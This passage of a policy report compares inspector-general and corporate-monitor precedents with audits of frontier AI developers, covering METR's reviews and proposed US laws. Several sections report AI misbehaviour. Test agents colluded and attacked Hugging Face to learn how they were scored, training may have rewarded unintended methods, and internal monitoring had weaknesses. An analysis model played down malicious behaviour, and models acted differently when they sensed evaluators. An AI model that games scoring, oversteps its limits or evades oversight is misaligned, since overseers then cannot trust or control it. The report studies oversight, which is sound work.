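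The second company, Hercules Construction, held seven contracts worth more than $130 million when investigators searched its headquarters. Hercules gave the IG $300,000 in certified cheques, which he used to pay a monitor he chose, so the monitor did not have to bill the company.

New York City set up a wider programme in 1996. CityLand's *IPSIG Agreements*, by a lawyer in the city's Law Department, describes one of the first agreements. The monitor could see all the contractor's books, files, computer records and correspondence. It could also report suspected crimes directly to the city and the police without telling the contractor.

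After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York City appointed monitors for the four construction managers clearing the World Trade Center site. The city was paying the companies for time and materials, which makes it easy to pad a bill, though nobody had accused them of anything. The Port Authority later used monitors on the rebuilding, including the Freedom Tower and the memorial museum, and those monitors reported to its own IG.

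It is hard to say how well the monitors worked. Thacher reports 59 arrests, 37 convictions, more than 200 companies barred from school contracts and at least $20 million in revenue and savings over five years. But he was describing his own work, and those results came from the authority's whole IG office, which had police and prosecutors on its staff and could veto any contract. CityLand reports that the monitors at the World Trade Center saved money and prevented crime but gives no figures for either.

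### Do monitors rescue the companies they watch?

Prosecutors charged Howell's former staff but not the company, and publicly cited the company's agreement to accept a monitor as one of the main reasons for not charging it. Thacher counts this as a success, but critics see a company paying to avoid prosecution.

Brian Aryai, a former federal agent, told the New York news site City Limits that monitors too often act "as expeditors" who help construction companies settle with prosecutors and carry on. As chief financial officer of Bovis's New York office, Aryai had discovered that the company was billing clients for two hours of overtime a day that favoured workers had not worked. He lost his job and took his evidence to the Justice Department. In 2012 Bovis agreed to pay $56 million in penalties and restitution for frauds going back to 1999, and Aryai eventually received a share of the settlement.

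Bovis was also one of the four companies with a monitor at the World Trade Center, so its wider fraud was already under way when the monitor arrived. An insider with access to the accounts exposed it years later. The monitor may not have failed, since the job was to watch one site and the padding may have happened elsewhere. But the case suggests that a narrow remit can make a company look more honest than it is. An evaluator whom an AI developer invites to examine one model could have the same effect.

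Other monitors have caught problems. Thacher Associates, which Thacher went on to run, got credit for flagging irregularities in $200 million of electrical contracts at a water filtration plant and other sites. The contractor paid $10 million to resolve the case. Aryai sells compliance services and was looking for monitoring work himself, so he was criticising his competitors.

Walter Mack, a former federal prosecutor and a registered monitor, thought the fees were the problem, because a monitor earning $30,000 to $100,000 a month may not want to risk that income by causing trouble. Another monitor, Nick Casale, wanted public ratings of what each monitor had caught and missed. The trade association has a code of ethics, but Goldstock said the association could not enforce it without running into antitrust law.

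Prosecutors and judges impose similar monitors on companies outside the building trade. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the government files charges and drops them later if the company keeps its promises, which may include paying for a monitor. A court can also order a monitor after a trial. In 2013 a federal judge who had found that Apple conspired to raise e-book prices appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department IG, to monitor its antitrust compliance for two years. Apple had to pay him, and it fought him over his fees and his requests to interview senior executives. Bromwich had earlier been on the other side of a similar fight, when Amtrak's general counsel hired him as a lawyer in her dispute with Weiderhold. Monitors' reports often stay secret, so a monitor can satisfy a prosecutor while the public learns almost nothing. In 2017 an appeals court refused to release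 a monitor's report on the bank HSBC, which had admitted failures in its controls on money laundering.

### What Merck had to show the GAO

The GAO can also examine the records of private companies that sell to the government. Federal law has long required most negotiated contracts to include a clause giving the Comptroller General access to records "directly pertinent" to the contract. In the 1970s the GAO tried to use this clause to study drug industry prices and profits, a subject that interested members of Congress. Several companies resisted, and lower courts disagreed about how much access the clause gave.

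Merck sold drugs to the Defense Department and the Veterans Administration at fixed prices. In 1974 the GAO asked for its cost records, including those for research and marketing, and Merck went to court. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the GAO could see records of direct costs such as manufacturing, but not records of research, marketing and administrative costs that Merck had not allocated to the contracts. The Court reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect the government from overcharging, but had limited the GAO's access so that one sale would not open a company's whole business to inspection.

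The GAO had waited nine years for the less revealing part of the records, since a drug company's prices have to recover large research costs. Like a drug, an AI model costs a lot to develop and comparatively little for each further use. If a federal agency bought access to a model at a fixed price, the same reasoning would probably let the GAO see what the developer spent running the model for that agency. It would probably not extend to the developer's records of training and safety research, which an AI auditor would most want.

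### What could an AI developer lose by refusing?

| Precedent | Who chose the watchdog | Who paid | What gave it a grip | Is there an equivalent for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak's IG | Chair of the company's board | Congress, through Amtrak | Annual subsidy | No |
| SIGTARP | President, with Senate consent | Congress | Bailout money | Not at present |
| New York's IPSIGs | Public agency, or the company from the agency's list | The company | Public contracts | Yes, federal contracts |
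| IPSIGs on the waterfront | Waterfront Commission | The company | Permission to operate in the port | No federal licence |
| Settlement monitors | Prosecutor, court or company, depending on the terms | The company | Threat of prosecution or a court order | Only after a suspected breach of the law |
| GAO under *Merck* | Congress, through the GAO's standing powers | Congress | A clause in a federal contract | Yes, but narrow |

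Federal procurement is the most available of these. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency could write such a contract to give broader access than the GAO's usual clause does, much as Barofsky persuaded the Treasury to do in the bailout agreements. It could also copy the Hercules arrangement, in which the company pays in advance and the public body chooses the monitor.

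Procurement would give the government less leverage over a developer than it had over Amtrak, which could not easily do without its subsidy. A developer with large commercial sales could give up a federal contract and keep building models. The government might also be reluctant to drop a developer whose models it relied on. The Federal Bar Association's panel asked in 2011 whether monitors were an option for federal contractors that had compliance problems but were "Too Big to Debar". Agencies could easily face the same problem with frontier developers, because there are only a handful to buy from.

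A company would find it harder to drop a monitor if its licence required one. The Waterfront Commission, which policed the port of New York and New Jersey, could make a cargo-handling company accept a monitor as a condition of continuing to operate there. The commission chose the monitor and received its reports, while the company paid. In 2012, a federal appeals court let the commission draw up a list of approved monitors. Nobody needs a comparable federal licence to train or release a frontier model, so Congress would have to create one.

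Prosecutors can already demand that an AI developer accept a monitor, as they can with any other company, but they first need evidence of a crime or some other violation. Much of what worries safety researchers, such as releasing a model after hurried tests, may be legal.

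## Who audits frontier AI developers now, and what are they allowed to see?

Almost everyone who examines a frontier AI developer from the inside either works for it or has its permission. Some invited outsiders have seen a great deal, including unreleased models. But an IG can read an agency's records without its managers' consent, and no private assessor of AI developers seems to have a comparable right.

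### The case for an auditor on the staff

Internal audit, which reports to the board, is the nearest thing most companies have to an inspector general's office. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts from the board's weak position. Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

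An auditor would have several reasons to distrust an AI developer's safety assessments. The company may never test for a dangerous capability, or its laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, while under pressure to release it. When Schuett wrote, the leading developers had promised to pause if their safeguards fell behind their models' capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff had a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards were good enough. Internal auditors could attend the meetings where staff make this decision, interview those staff and read the documents. A worried engineer could also talk to them without any secrets leaving the company.

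Schuett also mentions OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld information. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome, and that caution seems right given how little is public.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would add friction and could delay releases by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence it. It also requires people who understand both auditing and AI, and they are scarce because internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors as well, and eventually regulation. Even a good internal auditor has no one to appeal to if the board itself is the problem. The board was the problem at Amtrak, but there the IG's case at least reached committees of Congress.

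### What would internal auditors examine?

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three subjects for an audit:

| Subject | Examples | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of filters | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
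| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, power to override safeguards | Slowly | Low | Low |

Developers already focus most on models, where findings go out of date fastest. They hire or invite outsiders to test for particular dangers, and they obtain ordinary security certificates. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety policy.

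A company could employ all its internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or appoint a head of audit who brings in specialists. Employees are less likely than outsiders to leak secrets but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues think the third option offers the most flexibility, because the company can show the most sensitive material only to its own staff. Audits could be annual, quarterly, continuous or prompted by an event. More frequent audits stay relevant for longer but take up more of the safety teams' time.

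The company would also have to decide what its auditors may read. Policies and organisation charts show how the company is supposed to work, and internal reports and system designs add detail. Auditors need interviews, incident records, logs and code to find out what actually happens, but these are also the most damaging things to leak. The paper suggests reducing that risk with secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different auditors. An IG has a right of access to all of these materials from the start, whereas a developer could show its auditors only the organisation chart and still say it had an internal audit function.

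### Who has one?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly described an internal audit team that checks its management of catastrophic risks and reports to the board. Schuett found none, though a company might have had one without publicising it. Anthropic has a team with an explicit mandate to show how its alignment methods could fail. This is useful, but testing those methods is different from telling the board whether it can rely on what management says.

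The two developers that moved to go public in 2026 both chose Nasdaq, which does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires one, though companies may outsource it. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected, largely over the cost.

One was xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SpaceX listed on 12 June. SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, lists the main duties of the board's audit committee, which concern the accounts, the outside accountants and legal compliance. The list does not name internal audit, but it is not exhaustive and the board can add to it.

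Anthropic applied in October to list on Nasdaq. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the directors. If Anthropic creates an internal auditor post, the auditor might therefore report to a board more independent than most.

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for years. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so both presumably have a department for it. But a department set up to check financial controls may never look at a model's safety tests.

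### Four companies let METR in

The most active outside assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause severe harm. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and METR says these companies also give it access to models. According to Schuett, METR sees itself as a research organisation, not an auditor.

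METR used to concentrate on testing models before their release, but the 2026 entries in its *Updates* describe several projects that are closer to auditing. Its staff reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks. They also spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and later another three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

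The broadest exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR:

- its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working out an answer)
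- non-public information about those models' capabilities and about how the company used and monitored AI internally
- information on how quickly its AI was progressing.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It sent each company a private report, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

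METR acknowledges weaknesses in the exercise. A company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs this relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

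That dependence has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material to review the argument, and METR (2026) replied in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not examine whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave some non-public evidence out of its report, a limit that an IG would probably have found awkward.

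### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for information about how the test was scored. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

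OpenAI investigated and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

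The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

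OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger one. To test whether the new set was complete, they chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that agents in the set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their findings substantially.

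The tighter limits were on what they could ask. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It left out:

- similar behaviour during training since May
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and of its plans to prevent a repeat.

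In the Yellow Book's terms, the investigators could establish the condition but could say little about the cause. Only one of their questions asked directly about a cause: whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked them to add it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own inquiry found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour by rewarding agents for using unintended methods. The outside investigators could not check that account. They did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August.

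OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the independent report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had contained more than 100. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgement calls.

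METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for their openness. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was more critical, calling the terms "extremely restrictive" and asking for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Both reactions seem fair, because OpenAI volunteered more than any law is known to have required but also decided which parts of its conduct the investigators would not examine. That same week, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident.

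### Anthropic's offer of a desk

In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, who would stay longer and see more. Krywko reports that their access would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Amodei made the offer in an essay that also called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing as committing it to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but to the other measures only if the whole industry adopts them. METR's list of its work up to early November includes two further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but no such placement.

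Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving a right to redact had "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because federal IGs cannot publish secrets either, and an auditor who could publish anything would get little access to dangerous information. The weakness is that Anthropic would apparently decide for itself what counts as proprietary, whereas Congress receives the reasons when the Attorney General stops an IG's audit to protect a secret.

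Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards also expect evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to go easy on them. IGs face the same danger, as George Prosser admitted at the TVA. But an evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill has more reason to stay on good terms with the staff, because an IG who falls out with managers still has a right to the records.

### How much assurance does this access buy?

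Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The readiness estimates date from January 2026, and the cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Ready when? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, anything the company hides | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
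| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Elaborate deception, such as compromised monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million a year |

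At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors. Auditors try to detect deception only at AAL-3 and above. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers.

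The levels also measure how much of the company an audit covers. A developer may run many versions of a model, some with weaker safeguards than the public one, and it can change a filter or add a tool the day after the audit ends. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Even an accurate audit could have missed that model if it covered only OpenAI's products.

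In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice AAL-1. METR has since gone further in some respects, by examining how companies use AI internally and reading complete records of what agents did. But the four-company exercise covered one month and the OpenAI inquiry took six days, and neither was designed to examine how executives made safety decisions. The best practice at the end of 2026 therefore seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An IG's legal right to records is closer to AAL-3 access, though few IG offices would have the technical staff to use it on a frontier model.

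### Can auditors keep up?

The OpenAI inquiry covered more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for its three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and on another occasion they invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught those errors but expect that others remain.

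The investigators also had to run their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it played down plainly malicious behaviour. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Even so, they reconstructed a very complicated incident in under three weeks, which they thought would have been completely infeasible without AI.

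Models may also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer supposed AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect a test. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they cause harm.

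Audit teams are also hard to staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make auditors about as scarce and expensive as the engineers they check. Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

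Even small teams have found real faults. One METR employee took three weeks to find new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and two people did the same at OpenAI. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can presumably hire more people.

Auditors also do not need to match the developers' expertise in every area. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a thorough test of one model may be out of date by the time auditors publish the results. But a company's rules on who may approve a release change much more slowly. An auditor with ordinary skills can check whether managers followed those rules, and needs access to people and records more than expertise in neural networks. The auditor still needs specialists to judge whether the safety tests were any good.

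### Access by invitation and access by right

| Arrangement | What the auditor may see | Who sets the limits | Who can withhold information from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as proposed | Potentially everything | The board and management | The company |
| METR's four-company exercise | Leading internal models and selected information | Each company | Each company, for its own non-public information |
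| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transcripts, messages and researchers, for seven questions | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators | OpenAI, for non-public information |
| Anthropic's promised evaluators | Roughly what its own risk teams see | Anthropic | Anthropic, for sensitive, privileged or proprietary information |
| A federal IG | All agency records on its programmes | Congress, by law | The agency only where a law protects the information |

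An auditor with a right to records may still not get them quickly, as Amtrak's IG and the Department of Education's acting IG found. A company that cooperates willingly may well be more helpful than an agency that is reluctant to. OpenAI, for example, gave its visitors a larger set of transcripts within weeks of their first visit.

The right to investigate without an agreement matters more when a company is unwilling to cooperate, or only partly willing. METR could not have made a fifth company join its exercise. At OpenAI, the investigators reached their agreement on 29 July, more than two weeks after the main attack ended, and could examine only the dates and questions it covered. An IG with the same suspicions could have opened an investigation without an agreement, traced the agents' behaviour back to May, and returned six months later to check whether the fixes worked.

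## What auditing do current laws, bills and the White House accord require?

Illinois appears to be the only US state that legally requires frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require developers to use one, and Virginia is studying the idea. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Congress has not passed, would give some auditors rights close to those of an IG. Six companies have promised President Trump, in an accord with no legal force, to hire auditors by the end of December 2026.

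The European Union also has a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares the code and the accord with the two audits in the FRONTIER Act, one annual and one ongoing.

| | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Signatories, for their riskiest models | Six signatories |
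| Subject | Whether the company followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Whether the company's controls work |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least one report every six months | For each new model, with exceptions | Not stated |
| Access | Records, staff and systems | Records, staff and systems | Enough access to test the model | Not stated |
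| Who gets the report | The company, which passes on a redacted copy | The company and the Commerce Department together | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
| What the public gets | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary, where necessary | Nothing promised |
| After a bad finding | Fines if the company broke its framework | A written response; suspension of the model if the danger is imminent | Possible fines or withdrawal of the model under the AI Act | The company fixes the problem |

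### What the states have enacted

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, does not require an audit. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the developer decides how much to use them. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

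*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. California has a right to certain documents but still has no auditor to compare them with what happens inside the company. Ziosi thinks the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

Illinois has gone further by requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year under SB 315, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The law sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework, update it annually and issue a report before releasing a new model. The coalition supports this kind of law and commented on the bill's wording.

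Accounts of California's SB 813 differ because legislators changed the bill. When the bill passed the state Senate in January 2026, its title in FastDemocracy's *SB 813* referred to a "California AI Standards and Safety Commission". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is titled "Independent verification organizations", and the governor approved it on 9 September. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to identify safety standards and will set requirements for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems.

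The governor signed AB 1405 the same day, CIO Dive reported. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. The two laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to get audits. The Illinois law may create some demand, since a developer based in California presumably needs an audit if that law covers it.

Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission on technology to recommend how the state could license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

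### Europe's two kinds of check

The European Commission published its code for general-purpose AI in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

Under the code's first check, qualified independent evaluators must test any model that could cause large-scale harm, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it could also excuse a company that offered terms no evaluator would accept.

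The other check, on management, requires someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or a similar body that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. This is close to what Schuett proposed, and the auditor reports within the company. The EU's AI Office learns the results mainly from reports the company sends it.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An external evaluator under the code cannot trigger any of these measures directly, but a company that hides a bad result from the AI Office takes a serious risk.

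### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would require a "large" frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check its compliance each year. Breaking the framework could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

Such a law would partly supply what HEW's first IG had and AI auditors have lacked, a public rule to audit against. The company would still write the framework, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it. The company would have to publish a justification within 30 days of making a significant change to the framework.

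A "very large" developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO to continually assess its models, including those it uses only internally. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which is harder than judging whether the company followed them. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

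This is a criterion in the Yellow Book's terms, but auditors would find it very hard to apply. Tests can measure how often a safeguard fails, but auditors would have to judge how much medical research would make up for the failures, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree about that.

The bill's thresholds also leave a gap because a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. A well-funded laboratory that trained powerful models but sold almost nothing would be exempt from both audits, even though the bill states that internal use can be dangerous. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law.

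The continuing assessments might also start late. The duty begins 90 days after a developer grows large enough, or a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO that has room for a client, whichever is later. It never begins if no organisation qualifies for a licence.

### What an IVO could see, and whom it would tell

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would entitle an IVO to prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. An IVO would have one advantage over most IGs, who cannot compel anyone to talk, because a developer would have to make its employees available. Former employees could still decline to talk, and an IVO could not subpoena documents from a contractor or a cloud company.

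The developer could impose security rules on an IVO, but they would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its work in its report. The annual auditor would have weaker protections, since a developer could make it work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions may be reasonable for information about biological weapons, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding.

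After each assessment, the bill sets a short timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department simultaneously.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about each recommendation.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline it must publish a redacted copy of the report.

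Simultaneous delivery would remove the short delay that a seven-day letter allows. An IVO would have to report within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a model had gained new abilities. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

In the annual audit, by contrast, the auditor reports to the company, which has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send officials a redacted copy. Another clause seems to require the company to give the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. The drafters would need to settle which rule applies, since a regulator who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether the redactions are fair. The bill is clearer about IVO reports. Officials can see the full text on request, and the department can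 review a redaction that seems too broad.

Refusing an IVO access, or failing to respond to its report, could cost a company up to $1 million a day. A single violation could therefore cost up to $365 million a year, which a company earning many billions could afford. The Attorney General could also seek a court order to comply, which would probably worry the company more. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice, so in ordinary cases an IVO, like an IG, could recommend and publicise but could not order a company to act.

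An IVO could lose its licence if models it had approved had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a good reason to report problems. The risk of losing its licence matters more because the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

### Who could stop a model?

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

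Violating an order could bring civil penalties of $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. A court could review a final order, but it could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A developer might therefore lose several weeks before any judge considered whether the government was right about the risk. The Secretary would have to send every order to committees of Congress within three days.

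The arrangement gives enforcement power to an executive official instead of the auditor, as *Bowsher v. Synar* would require if the auditor worked for Congress. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary ignored an IVO's warning, nobody else could stop the model on that ground.

### The GAO would audit the market

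The bill would have the GAO report annually to two congressional committees on the market for IVOs, but not examine any developers. The report would cover how many IVOs are licensed, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones from entering the market, and how independent they are from the AI industry.

Still, the GAO might learn more than this task suggests, because the Commerce Department would hold unredacted reports from IVOs and the GAO has a general right to agency records. The bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests but not from GAO access. The Commerce Department's own IG could also examine whether officials had acted on an IVO's warning. Both watchdogs would be checking the official who receives the audits, which they already know how to do.

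Most IVO reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would need oversight. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. It does not direct IVOs to report to Congress, which would see the public versions of their reports, the emergency orders and an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed.

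### Would the state audits survive?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits, risk disclosure or incident reports. Illinois's annual audit requirement seems most likely to be preempted, along with much of SB 53. SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates auditors, so California could argue that neither imposes obligations on developers. States could also argue that the word "new" exempts older laws, although a ban on enforcing state laws would make little sense if it covered only future ones.

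In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the federal audits ever start, because the ban on state rules would apply even if no IVO had yet been licensed.

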